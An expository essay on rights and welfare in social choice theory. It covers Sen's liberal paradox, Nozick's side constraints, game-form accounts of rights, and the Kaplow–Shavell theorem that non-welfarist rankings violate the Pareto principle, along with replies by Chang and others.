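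An outside authority could enforce the bargain, but it would have to check that Prude actually reads the book as promised, which would intrude on exactly the kind of private matter that his right was supposed to protect. Checking the colour of a bedroom wall is easier, but an inspector would still have to enter the bedroom.

Contracts also don't settle how to rank the original states. A state in which Prude reads the book because he agreed to differs from one in which he reads it because an official assigned it to him, since a full description of a state includes how it came about. A contract can make the first state consistent with everyone's rights, but a judge comparing states in which nobody has made a deal still faces the cycle. Lewd and Prude may also never make a deal, because Lewd might like the thought of Prude reading the book but think it wrong to bargain over what another person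 reads.

### Meddlesome preferences

Another reply is that society shouldn't count preferences about other people's private business. The economist Julian Blau suggested in 1975 how to identify such preferences from rankings alone. Prude ranks "no one reads" first and "Lewd reads" last, and the choice between them is Lewd's private affair. Prude's own protected choice, between "no one reads" and "Prude reads", spans only part of that range. Prude therefore cares more about Lewd's choice than about his own. Lewd likewise cares more about Prude's choice than about his own, and the paradox depends on preferences of this kind.

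If we assume that people never have such preferences, the rule gives no guidance when they do. Tarrant argues that excluding some preferences seems inconsistent with the idea that each person is the best judge of his or her own welfare. This objection isn't decisive, because Prude can be the best judge of his own welfare without having authority over Lewd's reading.

A more plausible approach is to admit all preferences but give some of them no weight. The judge then has to decide which to disregard, and, as Arrow insisted, that is a value judgement. A rule that ignored every preference about someone else's private life would ignore Prude's disapproval of Lewd, but also a mother's hope that her adult son will stop smoking. Perhaps it should, if smoking is the son's decision, even though her motive is kind. But this means the judge needs to know where each person's private sphere ends before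 combining anyone's preferences, and the preferences themselves can't determine that.

### Should unanimity give way?

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way to individual rights. The principle counts a unanimous preference regardless of why people hold it, and in the book example each person's preference comes from wanting to control what the other reads. In 1976 Sen proposed distinguishing between what people prefer and which of their preferences they want society to count. Someone who respects rights may prefer one state to another but not want that preference to override another person's private choice.

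Suzumura's formal version of the proposal first combines everyone's preferences over their own protected pairs. In the book example, this gives the ranking "Lewd reads", then "no one reads", then "Prude reads". A "liberal" is a person who asks society to count only those of his preferences that fit the combined ranking. If Prude is a liberal, he still wants his preference for not reading the book to count, but he withdraws his preference for reading it himself over letting Lewd read it. The demand that Prude read it instead of Lewd is then no longer unanimous, so Lewd gets the book. The result is the same if Lewd is the liberal. Because a unanimous demand needs everyone's support, one liberal is enough in a group of any size, provided that the rights don't conflict with one another. A version of this solution also lets Rosa and Sunil each have the wall colour they want.

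The result can still depend on who the liberal is. In the four-state example used to prove Sen's theorem, society may choose *x* if Rosa is the liberal and *z* if Sunil is, though the choice also depends on how the ranking of protected preferences is completed. The solution fails if nobody is a liberal. A judge could then override the unanimous preference, but would have to explain why it is better to bring about a state that everyone likes less.

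One explanation is that people may not be better off when they get what they prefer. On Tarrant's reading, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill did not equate utility with satisfying the preferences people already have. He thought that making their own choices, including mistakes, helps people develop preferences they later regard as better. Socrates, for example, would not change places with a satisfied fool. If Mill is right, Prude and Lewd's current agreement is weak evidence about their welfare, and respecting their rights may serve them better in the long run. This explanation doesn't cover cases where both really would be better off with Prude reading the book, because rights then conflict with welfare itself. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a similar conflict arises for any value other than welfare.

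Jonathan Riley, another interpreter of Mill, applies the Pareto principle first to the choice of a code of rights, and then to the choices individuals make within that code. People could agree on a code that lets everyone decide what to read, and neither Prude nor Lewd could then appeal to their shared preference to override it. This is an attractive account of the role of unanimity, but the state in which Lewd reads may still be worse for both than the one in which Prude reads, so the Pareto principle no longer holds for states. People determined to meddle in each other's choices might also agree on a code that gave nobody such rights.

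Suzumura considers limiting rights instead, by drawing on comparisons of how well off people are. A person's right to have *x* rather than *y* would lapse if the worst-off person in *y* were at least as well off as the worst-off person in *x*. He proves that rights limited in this way are always consistent with the Pareto principle, as long as they don't form a closed chain. Suppose the levels of welfare in the book example are:

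| | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Lewd | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Lowest level | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Lewd's right to read the book lapses because the lowest level would fall from 5 to 1. Prude keeps his right not to read it, and the book stays unread. The method is consistent, but Lewd loses his freedom because Prude is badly off and hates the thought of Lewd reading the book. Anyone who believes in a right to read what one likes will think this gives too much weight to Prude's distress.

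### Experts and citizens

A conflict of the same form can arise when groups combine beliefs. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine a committee that must assess three propositions about climate change. Half its members are experts on emissions, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above a certain threshold cause warming. The committee lets each half decide the proposition it is expert on, and accepts any judgement that all members share.

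| | Emissions exceed the threshold | If they do, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | Yes | No | No |
| Experts on the link | No | Yes | No |
| What the committee must accept | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee's judgements are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Dietrich and List prove that this can happen whenever the propositions on the agenda are "connected", meaning that every two of them are linked. Two propositions are linked if accepting or rejecting one, and accepting or rejecting the other, are each consistent with some further set of judgements, but the two together are not.

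The proof follows the example. Suppose one rights-holder accepts *p*, another accepts *q*, and everyone accepts the further judgements, which are consistent with *p* and with *q* but not with both. The group must then accept *p* and *q* because of the two rights, and the further judgements because they are unanimous, so its judgements are inconsistent. Sen's theorem is a special case in which the propositions have the form "*x* is better than *y*".

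This conflict can also be avoided in similar ways. It disappears if at least one member always defers to others on the matters those others have a right to decide, or forms no judgement about those matters. It also disappears if the matters that different people decide are logically unrelated, as when each person lives alone on an island, but Dietrich and List think such cases are rare.

They point out that with expert rights, unlike liberal rights, the group can ask which procedure is more likely to reach the truth. Here the group has good reason to overrule the unanimous judgement, since each half of the committee rejects warming only because it rejects the proposition on which the other half is expert. If the experts are right about their own subjects, there will be warming, although no member believes it. If members also had independent evidence against warming, such as reliable temperature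 forecasts, their agreement would deserve more weight.

*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List 2004) extends Sen's result to the republican idea of freedom associated with Pettit. On this view, people are unfree if others have the power to interfere with them at will, even if those others choose not to. A servant with a kindly master is still unfree. List argues that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberty, and so conflicts with the Pareto principle in the same way. He adds that republicans can't easily avoid the conflict by restricting the range of preferences, because they want people's freedom to be secure whatever others happen to want. If a solution works only when the neighbours are tolerant, people still depend on their neighbours' goodwill, much as the servant depends on the master's.

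## Are rights part of a state's value or limits on how it may be reached?

Sen and Gibbard both treated a right as a power to settle how society ranks two complete states, and both found that such powers can produce cycles. Nozick thought this was the wrong way to understand rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he used the example of his right to choose between living in New York and Massachusetts. Once he chooses Massachusetts, states in which he lives in New York are no longer available, so nobody needs to rank them. In his account, people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and a social ranking then guides the remaining choices, "if there are any choices left to make" (quoted in Suzumura).

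### Side constraints and goal rights

Nozick described rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done". Course material from the University at Buffalo contrasts this with what he called a "utilitarianism of rights". A utilitarian of this kind wants as few rights violations as possible, and will violate one right to prevent several other violations. Under a side constraint, an agent may pursue any goal, including that one, but only through actions that violate nobody's rights. Nozick's reason was the Kantian principle that people may not be sacrificed or used for other people's ends without their consent. He concluded that the only legitimate state is one that does no more than protect rights to life, liberty, property and contract, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*.

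In *Rights and Agency* (1982), Sen treated rights as goals. On his account, fulfilling a right makes a state better, violating one makes it worse, and we judge actions by the states they lead to. State C in the town is then worse than state A because someone opens a resident's letters. The two accounts also differ about bystanders. If Sunil could easily warn Tess that someone is about to open her letters, a goal right gives him a reason to do so, but a side constraint does not, because he violates nothing by staying silent.

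Goal rights can also cover what people need to use a right. Gotoh, in *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism*, builds on Sen's proposal and points out that people differ greatly in how far they can exercise the same right. A blind resident has little privacy if a neighbour has to read her letters to her, even though nobody opens them without permission.

Sen also considered letting the value of a state depend on who is evaluating it, so that a person who opens a letter must judge the resulting state to be worse than a bystander does. He was sympathetic to the idea but did not recommend it.

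### Rights as permitted actions

A third account uses game forms. Peter Gärdenfors gave an early version in 1981, Robert Sugden developed it, and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura set it out in detail in 1992. A game form consists of a set of players, a set *Sᵢ* of strategies for each player *i*, and a function *g* that gives the outcome *g*(*s₁*, …, *sₙ*) of every combination of strategies. It does not include the players' preferences. A person's right consists of her freedom to use any permitted strategy and other people's duty not to stop her or use strategies forbidden to them. For example, a person may accept or decline an invitation to a party, but may not demand one at gunpoint.

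For the shirts, each person's permitted strategies are "white" and "blue", and the outcome is whatever pair of colours they choose. Suppose Rosa, who wants to match, and Sunil, who doesn't, rank the outcomes as follows, with Rosa's shirt first:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | (white, white) | (blue, blue) | (blue, white) | (white, blue) |
| Sunil | (blue, white) | (white, blue) | (white, white) | (blue, blue) |

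Neither knows what the other likes or will wear, so each avoids the colour that could lead to their worst outcome. Rosa wears blue and Sunil wears white. Rosa would have preferred (white, white), which differs from the result only in the colour of her own shirt. If her right makes her decisive over that pair, the result violates it. Yet she chose the blue shirt herself and nobody interfered, so it is hard to see how anyone has violated her right.

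Decisiveness can also give people too much power. If Rosa is decisive over both pairs of outcomes that differ only in her shirt, she can rule out both outcomes where the shirts don't match, which amounts to a right to match Sunil. Freedom to choose her own shirt only lets her rule out either the outcomes where she wears white or those where she wears blue.

Some rights do not depend on the holder's preferences. The police may not arrest someone without a proper warrant even if he would like them to. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura imagine a Hindu who longs to be a martyr. A government that executed him for his religion would violate his rights, even though he wants to be executed. A game form handles this case by excluding the execution from the actions the government may take.

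This account removes Gibbard's paradox, because no set of preferences can make the rights inconsistent. Sen's paradox remains, because free choice can still lead to a result that everyone likes less than some alternative, as it did with the bedroom walls.

People can't always avoid this by choosing the system of rights together, as a case constructed by Suzumura shows. One person cares only about results, while the other cares above all that people are free to choose their religion. They compare two systems. In the first, each person chooses a religion and decides whether to read a certain book. In the second, society chooses a common religion for both. Both people prefer the first system. But when they use the freedoms it gives them, the first person reads the book and the second doesn't, although both would rather it were the other way round.

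Sen accepted part of this criticism. He distinguished two aspects of liberty: the opportunity to achieve what we would choose in our private lives, and being in charge of the choice ourselves. He agreed that social choice theory had concentrated on opportunity and that this was not enough, but he thought looking only at who is in charge would be just as narrow. A Hindu may have a right to be cremated after his death, for instance, when he can no longer make choices. Gaertner and his co-authors accept the example and reply that someone else can act on his behalf, doing what he would have chosen. This reply answers the example, but it brings what the person would have wanted back into the account.

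Suzumura sees a conflict between rights and efficiency in a city whose small shopkeepers would go out of business if large retailers came in. The conflict exists only if the shopkeepers' right includes a real opportunity to make a living. If they have only a permission to trade, the retailers don't violate it, because the shopkeepers may still open their shops. A game form can express either version of the right, but someone has to decide which actions to permit, and that decision will usually depend on the likely results.

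### One infringement against five

The accounts differ when one infringement would prevent several others. According to *Consequentializing Constraints*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler defined an agent-centred restriction as, roughly, one that we sometimes may not violate even to minimise the total number of violations, when doing so would have no other morally relevant consequences. The infringements have to be comparable. Utilitarianism also forbids us to fail to maximise utility in order to prevent two other people from failing to do so, but only because our one failure would lose more utility than theirs combined.

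Suppose the town has grown and Rosa runs the post office. She learns that a gang is about to open letters belonging to five residents. She can stop the gang only by secretly opening one of Tess's letters, which contains the gang's address. Each opened letter lowers its owner's welfare by 1 and has no other effect. If Rosa opens Tess's letter, there will be one infringement and a loss of 1. If she doesn't, there will be five infringements and a loss of 5.

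Let *W*(*a*) be total welfare after action *a*, *V*(*a*) the number of infringements by anyone, and *v*(*a*) the number that Rosa commits.

| Objective | In symbols | Does Rosa open the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, subject to no infringement | Maximise *W*(*a*) among actions with *v*(*a*) = 0 | No |
| Welfare minus a price per infringement | Maximise *W*(*a*) − *pV*(*a*) | Yes, whatever the price |
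| Lexical priority | Minimise *V*(*a*), and use *W*(*a*) only to break ties | Yes |
| A constraint with a threshold | As in the first row, unless an infringement would raise *W* by more than *T* | No, if *T* is 4 or more |

Opening Tess's letter scores −1 − *p* and leaving it closed scores −5 − 5*p*, so raising *p* strengthens the case for opening it. Rosa also opens the letter if rights have lexical priority, even though that sounds like the strictest possible respect for rights. If *T* is 50, she keeps it closed unless the gang has at least 52 targets.

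Whose infringements we count matters more here than which objective we use. If the penalty *p* applies only to Rosa's own infringements, she leaves the letter closed whenever *p* is above 4. If lexical priority applies only to her own infringements, she always leaves it closed. If the constraint in the first row covers everyone's infringements, it forbids both of her options.

Sen's suggestion that evaluations may differ between people lies between these versions. Suppose Rosa counts each of her own infringements as a loss of *q* and each of the gang's as a smaller loss of *p*. She then leaves the letter closed if *q* is greater than 4 + 5*p*. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 50, she refuses to open it unless the gang has at least 26 targets. Assigning a finite loss to her own infringements therefore works much like a threshold.

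*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* discusses "New School" consequentialists, who claim that their theory can reproduce constraints of this kind. Giving special weight to one's own infringements is not enough to do this. Suppose Rosa will open five letters next week unless she opens one today and frightens herself out of the habit. Counting only her own infringements, she should open one today, but a side constraint still forbids it. The theory can reproduce the constraint only if it also gives more weight to what she does now than to what she will do later.

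This may be a good theory of what Rosa should do, but it doesn't produce a social ranking. Rosa ranks the state with five opened letters above the state with one, while a bystander, who opens no letters either way, ranks them the other way around. If both rankings are correct, we can't ask which state is better for the society as a whole, only which is better from a particular person's position.

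### Constraints that conflict and constraints at risk

Nozick claimed that rights are "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise their rights at once. This is plausible if rights only forbid actions, because a person can usually comply with every prohibition by doing nothing. Course notes from Pomona College give the example of a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing another. He must not kill that person. He may save the others if he can do so without violating a constraint, but he isn't required to, so he doesn't face conflicting requirements.

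Rights to assistance are different because they can't always all be respected. If every resident has a right to the fire brigade's help, and two houses catch fire when the town has only one engine, no action respects everyone's rights. The first objective then gives no guidance, while a finite weight on rights violations or a lexical priority still does. A defender of constraints can make the right conditional, so that residents have a claim on the engine only when it is free, but the constraint then doesn't determine which house the engine should go to first.

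Risk is a problem even for prohibitions. Suppose people have a right not to be run over, and each trip in Sunil's delivery van has a 1 in 2,000 chance of injuring someone. A constraint that forbids any chance of infringement would forbid driving and most of ordinary life. A constraint that forbids only chances above 1 in 1,000 would allow each trip. But over 2,000 independent trips, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so the same constraint would forbid a plan to make them all. Whether Sunil may drive therefore depends on whether we assess his trips one at a time or together.

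Lexical priority does worse. If it requires minimising the expected number of infringements, Sunil may not deliver medicine to a hundred people if the trip adds a one-in-a-billion chance that he will injure somebody. No benefit can outweigh even the smallest increase in the risk of infringement, which violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

Small risks are easy to handle if we count each infringement of a right as a fixed loss of welfare. If an injury counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a trip with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one counts as a loss of half a unit, and 2,000 trips count as a loss of 1,000 units, however we divide them up. But Sunil may then also run someone over on purpose for a gain of 1,001 units. A threshold rule that scales with risk has the same result. If an action with probability π of infringing a right must bring an expected gain of more than π*T*,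 the rule is equivalent to counting each of the agent's own infringements as a loss of *T*.

The better response is to separate intended infringements from merely possible ones. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that people may never *intentionally* kill an innocent person. A constraint like this applies to an assassin with a small chance of success but not to a careful driver. It leaves open how much risk the driver may impose, and weighing the risk against the benefits is a reasonable way to decide that.

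### Where should a constraint give way?

Absolute constraints are hardest to defend when the stakes are high. The Buffalo course material applies the absolute view to President Truman's decision to use atomic bombs against Japan. If the bombing violated civilians' right to life, it was impermissible, whatever it achieved. Many people accept that verdict, but fewer would accept it if the alternative were the death of everyone on earth. *Consequentialism and Side Constraints* (2009) examines five ways to defend absolute constraints in high-stakes cases and finds them all inadequate. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds a gap in Nozick's argument, which moves from claiming that something holds "to some extent" to claiming that it holds "entirely".

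Other deontologists, as the Routledge encyclopedia notes, allow constraints to be broken when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. The obvious objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If *T* is 50, Rosa may not open Tess's letter for a gain of 50 units but may do so for 50.1, so a trivial extra benefit to a stranger can make an otherwise seriously wrong act permissible.

Giving a rights violation a weight in a state's value also requires a number, and the verdict also changes when the gain exceeds that weight. But near that point the two options are almost equally good, so a slight error in the weight matters little, whereas a slight error in a threshold can mean committing a serious wrong. A defender of thresholds can say that the line is vague, like the line between a hill and a mountain, and that we can still recognise clear cases on either side. That seems right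 as a matter of ethics, though it doesn't help anyone who has to write the rule down.

A less familiar problem arises above the threshold. Suppose a town can reach a welfare total of 100 with no infringements, 160 with one, or 165 with three, and the threshold *T* is 50. If passing the threshold removes the constraint, the town should choose 165 and commit two extra infringements for 5 units of welfare. If it instead deducts 50 from welfare for each infringement, the scores are 100, 110 and 15, so it should stop at one. A sensible threshold rule therefore has to require a justification for each further infringement, which again makes it work like a deduction.

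### Is it irrational to forbid the lesser number?

Preston-Roedder, in *Civic Trust*, gives familiar examples of constraints. We may not steal a wallet to give the money to famine relief, or take one person's organs to save several others. He adds that the idea of constraints has drawn considerable criticism. Critics find it odd to care about violations yet forbid the action that would result in the fewest, since if opening one letter is bad, opening five is surely worse.

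The Pomona notes give the standard reply. The prohibition would be irrational if rights came from a goal, such as minimising the number of innocent deaths, but Nozick denied that they did. In the post office, Tess has a claim against Rosa that Rosa not open her letter. The five other residents have the same claim against Rosa, which she respects, so their complaint is against the gang. On this view, Rosa does not fail in her duty if more letters are opened, because she never had a duty to reduce that number.

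This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why anyone should want duties of that form. The six residents have a reason not to want them. Suppose they don't yet know whose letter will contain the gang's address, and each is equally likely to be that person. All six are then safer if Rosa is willing to break the constraint. If she would open one letter to save five, each has a 1 in 6 chance of having a letter opened. If she wouldn't, the chance is 5 in 6.

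If they actually agree in advance to let her do so, the difficulty goes away, because Nozick's principle forbids using people without their consent and Tess will have consented. If they never discussed it, Rosa can only say that Tess would have agreed, and Tess, who now knows the letter is hers, may say she doesn't agree. Gibbard's rule for waiving rights had the same weakness. The argument from equal chances is a good reason for the town to adopt a rule allowing such searches, but a weaker reason for Rosa to act as if the town had already adopted one.

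### Judging a state instead of choosing an action

A pure side constraint limits what agents may do but does not rank states. Someone who accepts it can hold both that Rosa would act wrongly by opening Tess's letter and that the state with one opened letter would be better than the state with five. Nozick's account therefore doesn't conflict with welfarism.

A historian comparing two towns isn't choosing an action, so a constraint on action has nothing to exclude. She has to decide whether rights violations in themselves make a town's state worse. If she decides they don't, rights affect her ranking only through their effects on welfare. She can still think that a past violation matters to what people should do now, for example that a thief should return what he stole.

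If she says yes, she has to rank histories as well as results. Suzumura uses the example of a father dividing a cake among three children. He can cut it into equal pieces himself, or he can let the children discuss how to divide it, and they might also choose equal pieces. To tell these cases apart, Suzumura and Pattanaik rank pairs (*x*, θ), where *x* is the outcome and θ is the procedure that led to it. A judge can then prefer the children's discussion to the father's decision even though every child gets the same slice.

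She also has to decide how much weight to give a violation against other things. Sen thinks the weight should reflect the priorities people themselves would endorse between personal liberty and getting what they want overall, so she has to ask about their political values as well as their desires. He also argues that comparing how strongly people feel doesn't settle the matter, because a person's claim over her private life rests on its being hers, however much her neighbours mind.

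Even a small weight can make her violate the Pareto principle. In the town, if she otherwise adds up welfare, any penalty above 0.3 for the opened letters makes her rank A above D.

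## Does valuing anything besides welfare mean that everyone is sometimes made worse off?

With a smaller penalty for the opened letters, the judge can still violate the Pareto principle. If she subtracts only 0.2, D scores 18.1 and beats A's 18. But if each resident had 6.05 instead of 6.1, the state with the opened letters would score 17.95, and she would favour A, where all three are worse off. In 2001 Kaplow and Shavell proved that almost any judge who gives weight to something besides welfare will violate the principle in some cases.

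### The theorem and its proof

Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, restate their theorem in a reply to critics. It concerns a function *W* that gives a number to every complete description of a society. Let *uᵢ*(*x*) be person *i*'s utility in state *x*, which we can take to be welfare. *W* is welfarist if it depends only on these utilities, so that *W*(*x*) = *W*(*y*) whenever everyone has the same utility in *x* and *y*. The proof needs two assumptions:

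- There is some good, such as food, that benefits everyone. If each person gets more of it and nothing else changes, everyone is better off.
- *W* is continuous in that good, so a small enough change in everyone's amount changes *W* by as little as we like.

If *W* is not welfarist, it must then violate the Pareto principle somewhere. In the town, suppose *W* equals total welfare, minus 0.5 if someone opens a resident's letters.

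| Step | In general | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Because *W* is not welfarist, there are two states *x* and *y* in which everyone has the same utility, but *W*(*x*) > *W*(*y*) | A scores 18 and C scores 17.5 |
| 2 | Let *y*⁺ be *y* with a little more of the good for everyone. Everyone is better off in *y*⁺ than in *y*, and therefore than in *x* | D gives each resident 0.1 more than C or A |
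| 3 | By continuity, if the addition is small enough, *W*(*y*⁺) is still below *W*(*x*) | D scores 18.3 − 0.5 = 17.8 |
| 4 | *W* ranks *x* above *y*⁺, though everyone is better off in *y*⁺ | A ranks above D |

With a penalty *p* and *n* residents, the conflict arises whenever each resident would gain less than *p*/*n*. Any positive penalty, however small, can therefore cause it, but the size of the penalty limits how much the judge can ask people to give up. With a penalty of 0.5 and three residents, she will accept any equal gain of more than a sixth of a unit each.

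In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), Kaplow and Shavell apply the argument to corrective justice, the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims. One hypothetical legal system follows this principle. In another, injurers pay fines and social insurance covers the victims, and everyone is as well off as in the first. Someone who values corrective justice prefers the first system. If the second system cost a penny less per person to run, she would presumably still prefer the first, even though everyone would be a penny worse off under it.

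A judge who lets privacy decide an ordinary conflict of interests can also end up preferring a state in which everyone is worse off, so the problem isn't limited to cases in which everyone is equally well off in two states, which may be rare. Suppose she ranks A above a state with opened letters and welfare of (10, 7, 1.4), which scores 18.4 − 0.5 = 17.9. If the same total is shared equally and the letters stay open, each resident has about 6.13. The score is still 17.9, so she still ranks A higher, although everyone is worse off in A. Kaplow and Shavell note that a rigorous version of this argument needs stronger assumptions than the main proof.

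Kaplow and Shavell have another argument that doesn't use continuity. If everyone is in the same position, as when all drivers are equally likely to injure and to be injured, then whatever is better for one is better for all. In such a case, whenever fairness leads to a different choice from welfare, everyone is worse off. Kaplow and Shavell give these cases special importance because the Golden Rule and similar tests of impartiality require us to reason as if we were all in the same position. The legal scholar Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, doubts that we can learn much from an imaginary case of this kind about a world in which people's positions differ. He also thinks that under a sensible theory of fairness, welfare would take priority in such a case.

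### One society or every possible society?

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in their comment *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, accepted the theorem's proof but objected that it covers only one society with fixed utilities. Social choice theorists usually take welfarism to mean ranking welfare lists the same way in every possible society. Deriving this stronger condition from the Pareto principle requires further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

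The difference matters for some views about justice. Suppose a judge ranks a town's possible states by total welfare if its residents all had a fair start in life, and by the lowest welfare if they did not. She could then rank state B above state A in a town with fair starts, but A above B in another town with the same welfare numbers and unfair starts. A fact other than welfare has changed her ranking, yet in both towns she prefers any state that is better for everyone.

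Kaplow and Shavell agree with this but call it irrelevant to their purpose. The ideas of fairness they have in mind distinguish between options within one society. Someone who thinks that punishments should fit crimes prefers a penal code under which they do to one under which they don't, even if both codes produce the same welfare. Their answer also works well for the opened letters example, because the judge ranks A above C although everyone is equally well off in both. But it does not cover other uses of non-welfare information. For instance, a judge who always counts Rosa's welfare double because she works hard satisfies Kaplow and Shavell's definition of welfarism, since her ranking of the town's states still depends only on the residents' welfare. They say that their formal framework would even allow giving more to a man because he is tall.

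### Can fairness give way only when everyone gains?

The simplest way to respect both privacy and the Pareto principle is to add up welfare and consider the letters only when two states have the same total. D then ranks above A, and A above C. But privacy almost never matters under this rule, because ties are rare. Kaplow and Shavell say they would not take seriously an idea of fairness that only broke ties.

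Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, gives fairness a larger role by treating it as a right that people can waive. He starts with any fairness criterion *F* that ranks all the available states, whether or not it respects the Pareto principle. Everyone has a right to the state that *F* ranks highest, and people may exchange it for another only if all of them prefer the other. If *F* has no ties, the procedure is:

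1. Find the fairest available state according to *F*.
2. If no available state is better for everyone, rank it first.
3. Otherwise, place every state that is better for everyone above it, and all the rest below it.
4. Repeat the procedure within each group until every state has a place.

Let *F* be total welfare minus 0.5 for opened letters, and let A, C and D be available. A is the fairest, but D is better for everyone, so Chang's procedure moves D above A and leaves C below A. The tie-breaking rule gives the same ranking, but the two rules differ when somebody loses. Suppose that in another state someone opens the letters and the residents' welfare levels are (7, 6.4, 5). The total is 18.4, so the tie-breaking rule ranks this state above A. Chang's procedure ranks A higher, because Tess would be worse off in the other state and has not waived her right.

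The procedure violates continuity. If we raise everyone's welfare in C, C ranks below A while each resident has 6, but above A as soon as each has 6.000001. Chang replies that any rule that gives one principle absolute priority over another behaves like this. Even leximin, a purely welfarist rule, does so. Continuity therefore isn't a requirement of logic, but Kaplow and Shavell have a more substantial argument for it. They say continuity requires only that fairness have more than an infinitesimal weight, and that their proof holds even if a judge caps the trade-off at a trillion to one. Under Chang's procedure, a saving of a billionth of a cent per person can outweigh any amount of unfairness.

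That is true only if the saving benefits everyone, and Chang thinks a change that benefits everyone differs in kind from one that leaves someone worse off. If Tess would lose a cent, she can object that the others are unfairly asking her to sacrifice for their sake, but she can't object in this way if she would gain a cent. This argument has some merit, but it gives tiny amounts great importance. A state with opened letters and welfare of (6.1, 6.1, 6.01) ranks above A, while one with (6.1, 6.1, 5.99) ranks below it, so a difference of 0.02 in one person's welfare determines whether the opened letters count for nothing or decide the ranking.

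Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, bases a new proof on this sensitivity. He considers the original continuity assumption problematic and replaces it with proximity preservation, a condition that stops small errors from growing into large ones. He argues that this condition is much weaker than continuity and that nobody who evaluates societies carefully could reject it. Chang had already answered a similar defence of continuity by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky. Chang argued that a social ranking should first describe what would be best if we had all the facts, and that only then should we ask how to allow for mistakes. This is a fair reply for a theory of value, but it won't reassure an official who has to estimate Tess's welfare and knows the estimate could be off by a few hundredths.

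Chang's procedure also makes the ranking of two states depend on what else is available. In the case of Prude and Lewd, suppose *F* counts only people's preferences about their own reading. If the book exists only in a language that Lewd can't read, "no one reads" ranks above "Prude reads". If Lewd then finds a dictionary, "Lewd reads" becomes available and is the fairest state. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so "Prude reads" now ranks first, above "no one reads".

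Kaplow and Shavell find it absurd that an option nobody will choose could reverse the ranking of two others. In their example, Bill is very rich and everyone else is close to starving. One reform would help everyone else enormously but cost Bill a cent and trivially breach his rights. Another would breach no rights but would cost Bill much more and help the others less. If only the first reform is available, Bill can veto it. If both are available, the second ranks above the status quo because it raises welfare, and the first ranks above the second because everyone prefers it, so Bill loses his veto.

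Chang answers that no reasonable theory of fairness would let Bill block the reform. This deals with Bill but not with the reversal, which also occurs in the book example. There Chang defends the reversal, arguing that whether Prude waives his right naturally depends on what Lewd could otherwise do. That makes sense for deciding what people should do next. It makes less sense for a historian comparing two past states of a society, because which of them was better should not depend on what other options people had.

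There is also a technical problem when amounts can vary continuously, because once the procedure has placed the best state, there may be no next-best state to place, just as there is no highest number below 10. Chang has a second version for such cases, but it may take infinitely many steps unless a welfarist rule completes the ranking. In practice, he would choose the fairest state unless a unanimous improvement was easy to find. He expects such improvements to be rare in a large population, partly because somebody will usually prefer the fairest state on moral grounds.

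### What should give way?

The theorem shows that three commitments conflict, but not which to abandon: giving real weight to something besides welfare, always preferring what is better for everyone, and continuity. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, argues that it therefore provides no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics. This seems right for someone who already thinks C worse than A. She has accepted that a state can be worse without being worse for anyone, and learns only that this belief sometimes requires accepting a small loss for everyone. But that may still change her mind, because it is easier to value privacy for its own sake when doing so appears to make no one worse off.

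#### Giving up the other value

The best reason to side with the Pareto principle is that concern for fairness usually begins with concern for somebody. If the letters the postmaster opens are Tess's, the judge who ranks A above D seems to take her side, but Tess, like everyone else, is better off in D, so it is unclear for whose sake the judge objects. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this kind of attachment to a principle "rule worship". Critics of equality make a similar complaint about lowering the better off to the level of the worse off.

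Kaplow and Shavell also leave room for fairness within a welfarist view, in four ways.

- People may care about fair treatment, so their welfare can depend on whether they get it. A punishment far too harsh for the offence may upset the public.
- A principle of fairness can be a useful guide to what promotes welfare. Making wrongdoers compensate their victims tends to deter wrongdoing.
- Teaching people to be fair makes them less likely to take advantage of one another in everyday life.
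- Welfarists can care about how welfare is distributed, as long as they judge the distribution by how well off people are.

These points explain much of the appeal of fairness, and they suggest why our reactions to cases like C may be unreliable. We learned to respect privacy in a world where people who open other people's letters usually do harm, and we may react the same way even when told that no harm results. But these points cannot persuade a judge who has considered all this and still thinks C is worse, because the welfare numbers already include every such effect.

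#### Limiting the Pareto principle

The principle is easier to limit when it concerns preferences than when it concerns welfare. Rosa and Sunil both want to bet on the number of visitors, but their unanimity deserves little respect because at least one of them has a false belief. Chang points out that applying the principle instead to people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they were better informed, could justify forcing a trade on two people who both refuse it. A defender of the principle therefore has to either respect preferences based on mistakes or allow paternalism.

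We might also exclude preferences about other people's lives. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a large majority so prejudiced against a small minority that removing the minority would raise total satisfaction. Few people think the majority's wishes should count in favour of doing so. Kaplow and Shavell ask how we could distinguish the preferences to exclude from others, since love for one's children and a taste for conversation are also preferences about other people. Ignoring a sadist's pleasure could even lead to more sadism, because he would appear worse off than he is and some distributive rules would give him more resources, which he could use for sadism. Chang's proposal avoids part of this difficulty by disregarding such preferences only when satisfying them would leave somebody worse off, but the judge still has to decide which ones to disregard in those cases.

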